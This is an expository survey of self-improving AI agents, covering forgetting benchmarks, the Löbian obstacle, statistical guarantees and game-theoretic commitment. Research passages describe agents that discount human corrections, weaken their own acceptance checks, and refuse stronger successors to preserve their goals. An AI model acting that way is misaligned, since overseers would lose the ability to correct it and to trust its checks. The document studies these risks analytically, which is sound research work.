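Yu and colleagues used all four parts to test ordinary self-modification and a version with some form of preservation. The table shows the agent's success rates (%) on earlier tasks after it had adapted to new ones.

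| Part that changed | Earlier tasks | Ordinary | With preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer service | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| Skill library (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Weights (Qwen3-0.6B) | Anatomy | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Memory (average of two models) | Three areas of mathematics | 81.6 | 83.3 |

In the workflow test, the agent started with a workflow built for simple requests to airlines, shops and telephone companies. A language model then rewrote it for up to three rounds, using records of failures on more complex requests. The preservation method added reminders to the prompt about the original workflow's goals, output rules and ways of avoiding failure.

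The ordinary workflow grew much longer as it got worse at simple tasks. The rewrites kept adding checks, which can help in a long task by catching a malformed result before it causes further errors. But the checks also rejected valid actions that were slightly unusual, and sometimes ended tasks that the agent could still have completed.

Both workflow scores were measured after the rewriting, so the 11-point gap reflects the benefit of preservation, not how far the ordinary workflow fell from its starting point. The gap amounts to eight of only 68 simple tasks, so some of it could be due to chance. With the smaller GPT-5 nano, the scores were 46.8% and 55.7%.

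The skill library could not grow in this way because it held at most 30 skills. The agent learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, and a language model wrote new skills after studying its failures. When the library was full, the system deleted the skills that the agent used least. A method for finding the area of a polygon is rarely useful in number theory, so new skills gradually replaced the geometry skills. The preservation method merged similar skills to make room and protected skills that had often been useful. Pruning a model can similarly remove an ability that the calibration data don't exercise.

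A small model updated its weights by training on its own correct answers to medical questions, one subject at a time. Elastic weight consolidation improved its final anatomy score by only 1.1 points, and with or without it, the score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A larger model, Llama3.2-3B, gained 1.4 points, from 68.9% to 70.3%.

The memory test measures erosion most directly because it includes a score from before the new tasks. The agent kept notes on how to solve problems, and its weights didn't change. Even so, its average on the earlier subjects fell slightly, from 83.9% before it studied geometry to 81.6% afterwards. When the system protected notes that had repeatedly proved reliable, the average fell only to 83.3%.

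### Replaying old tasks

Researchers can find out what an agent has forgotten by saving versions of it as it changes and retesting each one on earlier tasks. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) built *SEAGym*, a test environment that does this. In one experiment, a language model edited an agent's harness, including its prompts and tools, while the agent made five passes through 80 tasks. The tasks included command-line work and expert-level questions in mathematics and physics. The table shows how each saved version did when it attempted all 80 again.

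| Version | Tasks solved | Tasks stopped by errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 4 |
| After pass 1 | 38 | 7 |
| After pass 2 | 37 | 8 |
| After pass 3 | 42 | 6 |
| After pass 4 | 6 | 66 |
| After pass 5 | 43 | 5 |

SEAGym measures forgetting as the original score minus the final score, or zero if the final score is higher. The final version of the agent failed four tasks that the original had solved, but it solved 13 that the original had failed. Because of this net gain of nine, its measured forgetting was zero. The definition of capability erosion also uses an average, so it can miss such losses.

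Comparing individual tasks reveals these losses, but it can also make chance failures look like forgetting. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 25% chance of succeeding the first time and failing the second. Two of the four lost tasks may be such cases, because the agent alternated between solving and failing them in its first four versions.

The final score also doesn't show the collapse after the fourth pass. An edit had made the harness format some of its messages incorrectly, which stopped most tasks. The last round of edits corrected the format, and the agent then solved 38 tasks that the broken version had failed. Zheng and colleagues don't count this as ordinary forgetting, because one fault in the code had blocked many abilities at once. The agent couldn't do those tasks until the fix, but most of what it had learned was still in the harness.

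The agent recovered because the run continued long enough to fix the fault. In another run, which used only the expert-level questions, a version saved after the third pass solved 47.3% of a set of new tasks, but the final version scored zero on every test because of a similar fault. An engineer could go back to the earlier version only because it had been saved.

An update can also make an agent worse at tasks it hasn't seen yet, and replaying old tasks can't detect this interference. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) therefore measures it separately from forgetting when an agent uses one harness for a stream of different tasks.

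### Models that write their own training data

Most of these agents changed the text and code around a model. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduce SEAL, a method in which a model writes the data for changing its own weights. One version learns facts from short passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. A training program adjusts the model's weights on that list.
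3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers train the model to write more lists like those that led to the best answers.

The 7-billion-parameter base model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%, while training on implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%. Two rounds of the fourth step raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than training on implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

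These scores measure each update separately. In another test, the model learned a series of passages one after another, and the researchers retested it on the earlier ones after every update. Its performance on them declined gradually but didn't collapse completely. This decline is a side-effect loss, because the reward in the fourth step covers only the passage the model has just read, so a list that damages older knowledge can score as well as one that doesn't. Zweiger and colleagues suggest changing the reward to penalize such damage.

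*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) instead tests each SEAL update before accepting it. If an update causes more forgetting than a fixed limit, the system searches for the largest fraction of it that stays within the limit, and rejects the update if even a small fraction causes too much. Hoy and Celik compared three measures of forgetting over sequences of eight updates. The drop in correct answers to earlier questions worked better than the model's confidence or the shift in its output probabilities. All three allowed similar overall changes in those probabilities, so the size of a change is a poor guide to what the model has lost, as the curvature formula would suggest.

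The test requires an extra evaluation for every update, and Hoy and Celik note that a strict limit can block updates that would have helped overall.

### Training on old tasks again

Replay, in which the agent keeps learning from old tasks while it learns new ones, can also prevent forgetting. The agent doesn't need to know which weights or skills the old tasks use, but it must keep the old data and spend time training on it. If a fifth of its training examples are old, it needs 25% more examples in total to see the same number of new ones. Sanati and colleagues note that memory and computing requirements grow as the agent stores more old data and replays it more often.

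In simple networks, the best share of old examples depends on how similar the tasks are and how much training time remains, according to calculations in *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (2024).

Replay is less effective when an agent learns by rereading records of its past work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, reports that irrelevant records take up space in the model's context and that organized summaries help more than raw records. It also warns that an agent may reuse an old skill after the situation has changed, so preserving everything can cause errors. Replay also protects only the abilities that the replayed tasks exercise. For example, Sol lost its ability to handle "adaptability" tasks even though each round included tasks it had already solved.

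### When forgetting serves the objective

An agent doesn't need to remember how to do tasks that will never return. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging a long-lived agent by its average reward over an unlimited future, given limited computing power. By this standard, forgetting information that won't be useful again is not "catastrophic".

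In one example from Kumar and colleagues, an agent must predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. The digit changes with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know but could learn from past digits if it had enough memory. When the agent can store only one bit, they have it store the latest digit, replacing the previous one. If it expects a change 60% of the time, it can predict a change at every step and expect to be right 60% of the time. If it instead used the bit to record whether changes were common, it wouldn't know the latest digit and could only guess.

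Whether an agent should accept a loss on old tasks therefore depends on how often they will return. In the two-weight example, a penalty with λ = 1 gives up 0.42 of improvement on new tasks and avoids 4.97 of damage on old ones. If losses on both kinds of task matter equally, the penalty is worthwhile when old tasks make up more than about 8% of future work. Below that share, an agent that understood the consequences would choose to forget, making the loss a chosen reduction. A saved copy can make this choice unnecessary if the agent recognizes when to load it.

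The losses in Yu and colleagues' workflow test are harder to justify because the ordinary workflow also did worse on the new tasks. With GPT-5.1, it solved 23.9% of the new complex tasks, compared with 33.4% for the workflow with preservation, though most of that difference came from the shopping tasks. With GPT-5 nano, the figures were 22.8% and 26.7%. The ordinary rewrites were therefore the worse choice even if the agent never had to do the simple tasks again. Preservation also slightly improved scores on the last subject in both the skill and weight tests. The local theory predicts that preservation should slow new learning. The results probably differed from that prediction because the old abilities also helped with the new tasks, or because the limits on change kept the agents from overreacting to a few failures.

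## Agents that need a guarantee before they change themselves

Replaying old tasks shows how well an edited agent does on those tasks, but not how it will do on others. A more cautious agent might refuse to change itself without a guarantee that the new version will be good, but this requirement can limit what it becomes. An agent that demands a mathematical proof may be able to approve only successors that reason in a weaker logic than its own. An agent that demands a statistical guarantee has to limit how complex its models can get, though it doesn't have to make them simpler.

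### Acting only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem with proofs in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes it with a simple agent. The agent has a default action and a suggester, a clever but untrusted program that looks for something better. The suggester must supply a formal proof that its proposal has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof, follows the proposal if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default action. A Gödel machine works in much the same way.

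The proofs use a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A common choice is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent.

Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor with the same goal and design. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, because a successor worth building would find plans the agent hasn't thought of. Instead, the agent has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only on what it can prove, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good. The obstacle is the second claim.

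Weaver (2013) gives a simpler example in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. A machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory the machine uses. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence A. The machine then knows that A is provable, but it can't conclude that A is true. It has to go through the proof line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can never act on A.

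### Löb's theorem

Let □A mean that the theory T proves A. Löb's theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognize. If such a theory proves

□A → A,

then it also proves A. In other words, a theory can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only for sentences that it proves anyway. A theory that proved this for every sentence would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

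The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A", or □L → A. Suppose that T proves □A → A. The following steps are all valid inside T:

1. If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent sentence □L → A.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so if T proves L, it also proves □L.
3. Together, these give a proof of A. Therefore □L → □A.
4. By assumption □A → A, so □L → A.
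5. This is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
6. T therefore proves □L as well, and with step 4 it proves A.

If A is the sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

However, a theory can prove such statements about a weaker theory. For every sentence A, one can add to T the axiom "if T proves A, then A". An agent using this larger theory can rely on anything T proves. But Löb's theorem applies to the larger theory too, so the agent still can't rely on everything its own theory proves.

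### Three successors and then no more

Repeating this step gives a chain of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory add the axioms that let an agent rely on the previous one. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts with T₃ and always chooses the strongest successor it can approve.

| Agent's theory | Can rely on proofs in | Strongest successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
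| T₃ | T₂, T₁ and T₀ | One using T₂ |
| T₂ | T₁ and T₀ | One using T₁ |
| T₁ | T₀ | One using T₀ |
| T₀ | None of these theories | None |

The agent can approve three successors in a row, but the third can't use this argument to approve a fourth. Fallenstein and Soares start their chain at T₇, which allows seven successors. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand, but the chain would still end.

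The agent can't avoid the problem by leaving its code unchanged, because the unchanged agent is also a successor that uses the same theory. This causes a further problem for Gödel machines, which must prove that a change is better than carrying on as before. A Gödel machine can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case the unchanged machine might later accept a false proof that happened to recommend the best possible action. The machine therefore can't prove that any change would be better than waiting.

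The successors lose logical strength. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, then an agent using T₁ can prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that sequences of a certain kind always reach zero. An agent using T₀ can prove this for any particular starting number, but not for all of them at once. Very few practical tasks depend on such theorems. The successor could also have more memory, a faster processor and a better suggester, so it could be far more capable than the agent that built it. It mainly lacks the ability to approve further successors.

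Under the same rules, an agent at T₀ can't get that ability back, because adding the missing axioms would be a self-modification and T₀ can't prove that those axioms are true. An engineer could put the axioms back.

The agent foresees this loss and chooses it, even though its goal doesn't favor a weaker logic. It accepts one because its designers required a proof for every change, and no successor with an equally strong theory can meet that requirement.

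### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares show how letting an agent trust its own theory anyway could go wrong. Their example is an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step.

The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. If everything it proves is true, the button gets pressed either way, so waiting now is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

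An agent that uses ZFC presses the button, because it can't prove that waiting is safe. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents some bad decisions as well as good ones, and a solution has to remove it without bringing back the paradox. The argument doesn't depend much on formal logic. Paul Christiano and others designed a system that uses probabilities to avoid the obstacle, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, it is subject to almost the same paradox.

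### Ways around the obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares describe a partial solution that uses an endless sequence of sound theories. An agent using one theory can trust the next only for statements that something holds at every time, where a program can check each time separately. For example, a program might check "The AI does not destroy the world up to time t" for each t. The agent can approve an unlimited series of successors. It keeps losing logical strength, because each theory is unable to prove the consistency of the one before it, but it never reaches a last theory.

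No finite period of waiting can show that "Someone eventually presses the button" is false, so it isn't a statement of this kind. To make the method work for expected utility, Fallenstein and Soares have the agent discount future rewards so that the weights add up to a finite total. If a plan were worse than the default, a calculation over a finite number of steps would then show it. But this excludes goals for which delay doesn't matter.

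Weaver first considers letting the machine act on a proof that A is provable, as if it had proved A itself. This solves the problem with the assistant but not a similar one, in which the machine may act only if some property holds for every number. The machine might prove that each individual case is provable and still be unable to prove the general statement.

Weaver's own solution extends a theory with the notion of an "assertible" sentence, one with a perfect rational justification. In the extended theory, any sentence implies that it is assertible, and one can prove that every one of its theorems is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves a false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that such a sentence is assertible. Designers who accept the original theory could therefore let a machine act on arithmetical sentences that it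 has shown to be assertible.

However, the theory can't include the rule that every assertible sentence is true. To see why, let K be the sentence "K is not assertible". If K were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts K, so K is false. Since K is false, the rule would imply that K isn't assertible. But that is what K states, so K would be both true and false. The theory must also use intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. The machine can approve a successor only because its designers have told it to treat "assertible" as good enough.

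Other logicians have changed the rules for knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, identifies four conditions that together produce Löb's theorem:

- The agent can reason about sentences that refer to themselves.
- If it knows A, and knows that A implies B, then it knows B.
- If it knows A, then it knows that it knows A.
- It knows every theorem of the logic.

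The most widely used logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once they allow self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach argues that the third condition is the natural one to drop, because people can clearly reason about such sentences and all the usual logics of this type include the second and fourth conditions. The resulting agent may know something without knowing that it knows it, which could be a reasonable description of a person. Dropping the third condition doesn't help an agent whose knowledge consists of what a formal theory with arithmetic can prove, because provability in such a theory meets all four conditions.

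### Agents that use expected utility

Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, so an agent that weighs expected utility might avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which such an agent would not want to modify itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

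In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every possible observation. Such an agent gains nothing by modifying itself if only its outward behavior affects the results. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already made every decision and never has to trust a later version of itself.

Another version makes one decision at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice and can't remember its first choice the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to its other choice being red, red is worth 5p dollars and green is worth 10(1 − p). When p is above two-thirds, it chooses red and may end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent that foresaw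 this would have a reason to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that such coordination failures don't occur. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one later decision, and that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, no self-modification can look better than the best alternative by more than ε.

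Under these assumptions, the agent has no reason to make itself less capable, but also no reason to improve itself. This result is limited because the theorem assumes that a self-modification is as good as an action that leads to the same behavior without it. That ignores the memory and computing time a module uses, which are the most ordinary reason for an agent to delete one. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent could recognize a more capable successor as an improvement.

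### Guarantees from data

Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in a successor's code. The self-editing agents in recent experiments don't prove that their changes are good. Some, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test them instead, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't limit them. These agents face a statistical problem, because they can keep making changes that improve their test scores until the scores no longer predict how they will do on new tasks.

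In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that changes its own models can still be guaranteed to learn. They consider a demanding guarantee. For any chosen accuracy and confidence level, some number of examples must be enough for the agent to get that close to the best model available to it, with that confidence, whatever distribution the examples come from.

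Whether this is possible depends on the VC dimension of the agent's class of models, which is the size of the largest set of points that the models can label plus or minus in every possible way. For example, a model might label points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 1 can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because that requires crossing zero twice and each crosses at most once. In general, polynomials of degree at most d can take any chosen values at d + 1 points, so they can produce every labeling of those points. They can't produce alternating labels on d + 2 points, because that would require d + 1 crossings, so the VC dimension is d + 1.

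Now suppose the agent may raise the degree by one whenever its objective favors doing so. The best fit to its existing data never gets worse, because every polynomial of the old degree is still available. With 20 different points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels perfectly, even ones chosen by coin toss. In that case, its predictions for new points would be right only half the time.

### The learnability boundary

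Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if all the models the agent could reach, taken together as one class, have a finite VC dimension. If the polynomial agent can never go above degree 10, their VC dimension is at most 11 and the guarantee holds. If it can keep raising the degree forever, no number of examples is enough for every distribution, whatever the training method.

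Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately isn't enough. Suppose each class contains only one model, which labels some finite set of points plus and everything else minus. Each class then has a VC dimension of zero. But if the agent can switch to the class for any finite set, it can produce every labeling of any finite number of points, so the combined VC dimension is infinite.

In this case, an agent that gains capacity can represent more than before, but it loses the guarantee that it can learn from a limited amount of data. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can lose this guarantee by following its own utility function, but this result assumes that the function directly rewards extra capacity. Without such a reward, an agent that can increase its capacity could still lose the guarantee, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

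### The two-gate rule

To stay within the boundary, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if it passes two tests:

1. The new model's error on a separate validation set must be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ.
2. The new class of models must lie within a larger class, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is no higher than a cap K. The cap may depend on the amount of training data.

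Here ε is a margin for chance. With high probability, the validation error of every model in the larger class is within ε of its true error. The rule subtracts the margin twice because the old model may have looked worse than it is and the new one may have looked better than it is. The remaining τ is the smallest real improvement the rule is meant to ensure.

Suppose ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1. The validation error must then fall by at least 7 points, for example from 20% to 13%. In the worst case, the true error still falls by one point, from 17% to 16%. If the first model's true error is 20% and the best possible is 5%, the agent can accept at most 15 changes, since each reduces the true error by at least one point.

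The rule rejects many useful changes. A change that lowered the validation error by 5 points would fail the first test, even if the improvement were real. Raising the cap makes that test stricter, because ε grows roughly in proportion to

√((K + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the margin fails. With δ at 5%, raising K from 2 to 20 increases a margin of 3 points to about 6.4, so the validation error would have to fall by nearly 14 points. The agent would need about 4.6 times as many examples to keep the original margin.

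In two experiments with self-editing agents, the score comparisons in *Self-Harness* resembled the first of these tests, and Xu's limit on added lines resembled the second. A limit on lines of code is only loosely related to VC dimension, and nobody has an easy way to calculate a reliable limit for a whole agent with tools and memory. Wang and colleagues regard this as the main practical problem.

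### A cap on growth, not a reason to shrink

The boundary gives an agent a reason to stop growing but not to shrink, because an agent below it already has the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only how close the agent gets to the best model in its class, and a very small class may contain no good models. For example, an agent that can only answer "plus" satisfies the guarantee perfectly because it has nothing to learn.

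Losing capacity can even destroy the guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that some problems stop being learnable when an agent moves to a machine with a fixed, limited memory, even if the VC dimension is finite. For example, the class of models that divide a line at a single cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. If an agent can store only 256 cutoffs, and the true cutoff and most of the data lie between two adjacent ones, the agent can't learn the true cutoff accurately.

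The second test never stops an agent from shrinking its class, because any subset of a permitted class is also permitted. Only the first test protects existing abilities. Because it measures average error, an agent could pass it and still lose many rarely used abilities, much as a pruned network does.

The guarantee also requires that the examples be independent draws from a fixed source and that the agent set the cap and the margins before it looks at the validation data. Agents whose tasks change over time, or whose own actions affect which data they see, don't meet the first condition. The theorems cover changes to one part of the agent at a time, so an agent that edits its model, memory and tools together needs a limit on everything it could reach by combining those edits. The results are stated in numbers of examples and don't account for computing time.

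An agent that lost the guarantee by crossing the boundary might still learn well, though it couldn't rely on this theory to show that it would. The guarantee covers the worst possible distribution, and large neural networks often do much better on real data than such worst-case bounds predict.

The agent must also be unable to weaken the two tests. If it can edit them, its utility function may give it a reason to loosen the cap. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the tests permanently, having someone else enforce them, or requiring every edit to the tests to preserve the cap. The last option needs another check on whatever approves those edits, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

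In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) consider changes that make an agent harder to correct. An agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might gradually give the corrections less weight. It may keep doing well at its task while the same amount of correction has less and less effect. The agent could also simplify its model of the world by removing distinctions that don't affect its reward, such as those it would need to understand a correction about deception or consent.

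The second case would be a side-effect loss. The first would be a chosen reduction if the agent changed itself because it expected corrections to lower its reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that many agents could have this incentive, but so far their only support is theory and a small synthetic study. They propose adding "learnability floors", minimum levels of learning ability that no edit may go below, and reserving some capacity for future corrections. An agent scored only on its present task would see that reserve as idle and, by the resource balance principle, have a reason to use it for something else. The floor would therefore need the same protection from the agent's own edits as the two tests do.

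## Giving up options, or refusing to build a stronger successor

An agent that demands proofs or statistical guarantees holds back because it can't be sure what a change will do. An agent may also limit itself because of what other agents will do. In a conflict, it can sometimes get a better outcome by visibly giving up an option. It may also decline to build a stronger successor that might work against it. Of these two choices, only giving up an option reduces what the agent can already do.

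### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight towards each other, and each must choose whether to swerve. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does better by going straight if the other swerves, and by swerving if the other goes straight. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, but the payoffs don't determine which one swerves.

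In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and going straight is worth 4q. These are equal when q is one half. Each driver then expects a payoff of 2, and they crash a quarter of the time.

If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, as in the version Collins describes in *Strategic moves and commitment*, the other driver can get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, and so swerves. The driver without a steering wheel has lost an option but gained influence over the other's choice, and gets 4, twice as much as in the random equilibrium.

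The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. This is because a binding commitment leaves the opponent with the last chance to avoid a result that both would hate. He concluded that intelligence, money and physical strength are not always advantages in bargaining.

### What makes a commitment work

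The commitment works only if the other side sees it. If a driver throws away the steering wheel unnoticed, the other driver still swerves only half the time. The first driver's expected payoff stays at 2, and they can no longer react to anything else on the road.

The other side also has to believe that the commitment will hold. In Schelling's example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he can truthfully refuse. But the commitment may not change the outcome if the seller can find the third party and pay a small sum to cancel the bet.

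If a software agent deletes a module to commit itself, keeping a stored copy defeats the purpose, because the opponent can expect the agent to restore it. But being software may make other commitments easier. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make honouring its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify this change.

Finally, the agent has to commit before the other side does. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels, both get 0. Schelling describes people bargaining by letter, where each offer becomes binding when its author signs it, but the other side learns of it only on delivery. Both may then sign incompatible offers.

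Being able to commit can leave everyone worse off. Suppose both drivers decide at the same moment whether to throw away the wheel, and each then sees what the other did. If neither commits, they play the random equilibrium, which is worth 2 to each. If the other driver commits with probability c, committing is worth 4(1 − c), and not committing is worth c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c. These are equal when c is two-thirds. In that equilibrium, each driver expects about 1.33 instead of 2, and they crash 47% of the time instead of 25%.

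### Abilities that invite threats

Lacking an ability can also protect an agent. Threatening a bank manager at night is pointless if a time lock prevents the manager from opening the vault. Suppose a robber would gain 10 from an open vault, and the risk of the attempt is equivalent to a loss of 4. The robber should try only if the chance that the manager can open the vault is above 40%. The lock protects the manager only if robbers know about it, which is why some trucks carry signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks.

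Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives more extreme examples. A person could avoid extortion by having a court freeze his assets, or by breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. The secret ballot similarly makes it pointless to threaten voters, because they can't prove that they obeyed. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because otherwise someone could threaten voters into giving it up.

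Ignorance can have the same effect. A kidnapper who can't reach the victim's family can't collect a ransom, so a family known to be unreachable is a poor target. But Schelling warns that this works only before the kidnapper acts. After that, a family that can't receive the ransom demand can't save the victim.

These chosen reductions belong with the commitments and signals on Bostrom's list of exceptions to cognitive enhancement. They are usually narrow. The manager, for example, gives up one ability at certain hours and would still benefit from a larger bank or better staff. An agent also has to consider what else it might need the ability for. A driver without a steering wheel can't avoid a child in the road, whereas the manager's restriction ends when the time lock opens in the morning.

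### The argument against building a successor

If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the usual view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. Salib disagrees, and the paper makes three claims:

1. An improved system would threaten the original for the same reasons that a smarter-than-human AI would threaten humans.
2. A system able to improve itself will probably recognize this danger before it knows how to avoid it.
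3. Such systems could jointly resist improvement, even if each would be tempted to improve because of competition.

### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans had already made a related argument with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his "jungle" economy, each agent has a level of power and can take everything from anyone with less. An AI that wants only to make paperclips starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specializes in accumulating power.

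Suppose the paperclip AI has enough metal for 1,000 paperclips. A power specialist would soon become stronger than the paperclip AI and take the metal for its own goal, leaving no paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It does switch on a research specialist, such as one that looks for ways to make paperclips out of wood, because this specialist has no power and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research specialist won't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason. In this model, the AI refuses to become more powerful but keeps getting better at making paperclips.

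The paperclip AI might try giving the power specialist the goal of handing over whatever it acquires. Gans answers that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it would keep accumulating power, using resources that could have become paperclips. He acknowledges that his conclusion fails if one integrated AI can improve itself and keep its original goals.

The model's main assumptions are that an AI can improve only through narrower specialists and that it can't solve alignment, the problem of giving another system the goals one intends. Salib considers both too strong. The self-editing agents in Xu's experiment are evidence against the first, at least for modest improvements. The model also seems to need some protection for weak agents, because under the rules of the jungle, humans could take the paperclip AI's metal whether or not it built a specialist.

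### Whether the successor would share the original's goal

Salib's version doesn't require specialists. Suppose a paperclip AI builds a stronger system with the same objective. If the objective counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, the two compete, and the stronger one has a reason to eliminate the weaker.

The AI and its successor could instead share a single objective, or the AI could retrain itself and become the successor. Salib argues that neither option is safe, because a system may learn a goal that differs from the one its training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, a paperclip AI might learn to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting, which is faster.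 The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would regard it as a failure.

One reply is that an agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to resist being replaced. Bostrom argues that preserving goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a software agent can copy itself or change bodies. Salib accepts in a footnote that an AI might welcome being replaced by a successor that perfectly shared its highest priorities. The argument that an agent would refuse to build a stronger successor therefore depends on the risk that the successor's goals will differ, unless the original agent's goal refers to the agent itself.

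How much risk an agent should accept depends on what it could gain. Suppose a successor would achieve 100 by the original's standard if it shared the goal, and nothing if it didn't. An agent that expects to achieve 10 by itself should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%, while one that expects to achieve 95 should require a chance above 95%. Salib's argument is therefore stronger for agents with modest goals than for agents with ambitious goals that they can't achieve alone.

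Even an ambitious agent may do better to wait. If a successor built now has a 50% chance of sharing the agent's goal, building it is worth 50. Suppose further research would raise the chance to 95%, but the delay would reduce what a successor could achieve to 90. Waiting is then worth 85.5. This supports Salib's prediction that such systems will pause until they have solved alignment, rather than refuse forever.

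### Copying a goal

Copying a goal may also be much easier than instilling one. Humans have to get their goals into a system that starts without them, but an AI can copy its entire network, including its goals, without understanding how the network represents them. A thousand copies working together could achieve far more than one.

Salib's first answer is that training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so its learned goals probably refer to itself. A copy of a system that wants to bend metal would then want to be the one bending it, which would make it the original's rival. The second answer is that large groups, such as companies and governments, often act in ways that none of their members want. Neither answer seems decisive. A system might equally learn to care about a task's result, regardless of who does it, and the original could limit what its copies may do or how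 long they run.

Exact copying doesn't help once an agent wants to change the network. Salib notes that learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, so an agent can't simply move them into a new design. But it could make each successor only slightly different from the last. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level AI systems might first build a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust, using the training methods that humans had used on them. Those methods would probably work for the AI if they had worked for humans. An AI that knew they had failed would have Salib's reason to hold back.

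### Small improvements

Some improvements hardly threaten an agent's goals. Replying to comments on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib agreed that a slightly faster processor was less likely to cause a problem. He limited the argument to improvements that could plausibly change a system's goals in unplanned ways, and suggested that safer improvements were less likely to transform what the system could do.

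Small steps can add up, though, and so can their risks. Suppose each step raises what an agent can achieve by 10% and has a 1% chance of changing its goal. After 24 steps, the agent could achieve about ten times as much, with a 21% chance that its goal had changed. If a changed goal is worth nothing to the original agent, the expected gain is still nearly eightfold. On the same assumption, an agent should refuse a 10% improvement only if the chance of changing its goal is above about 9%.

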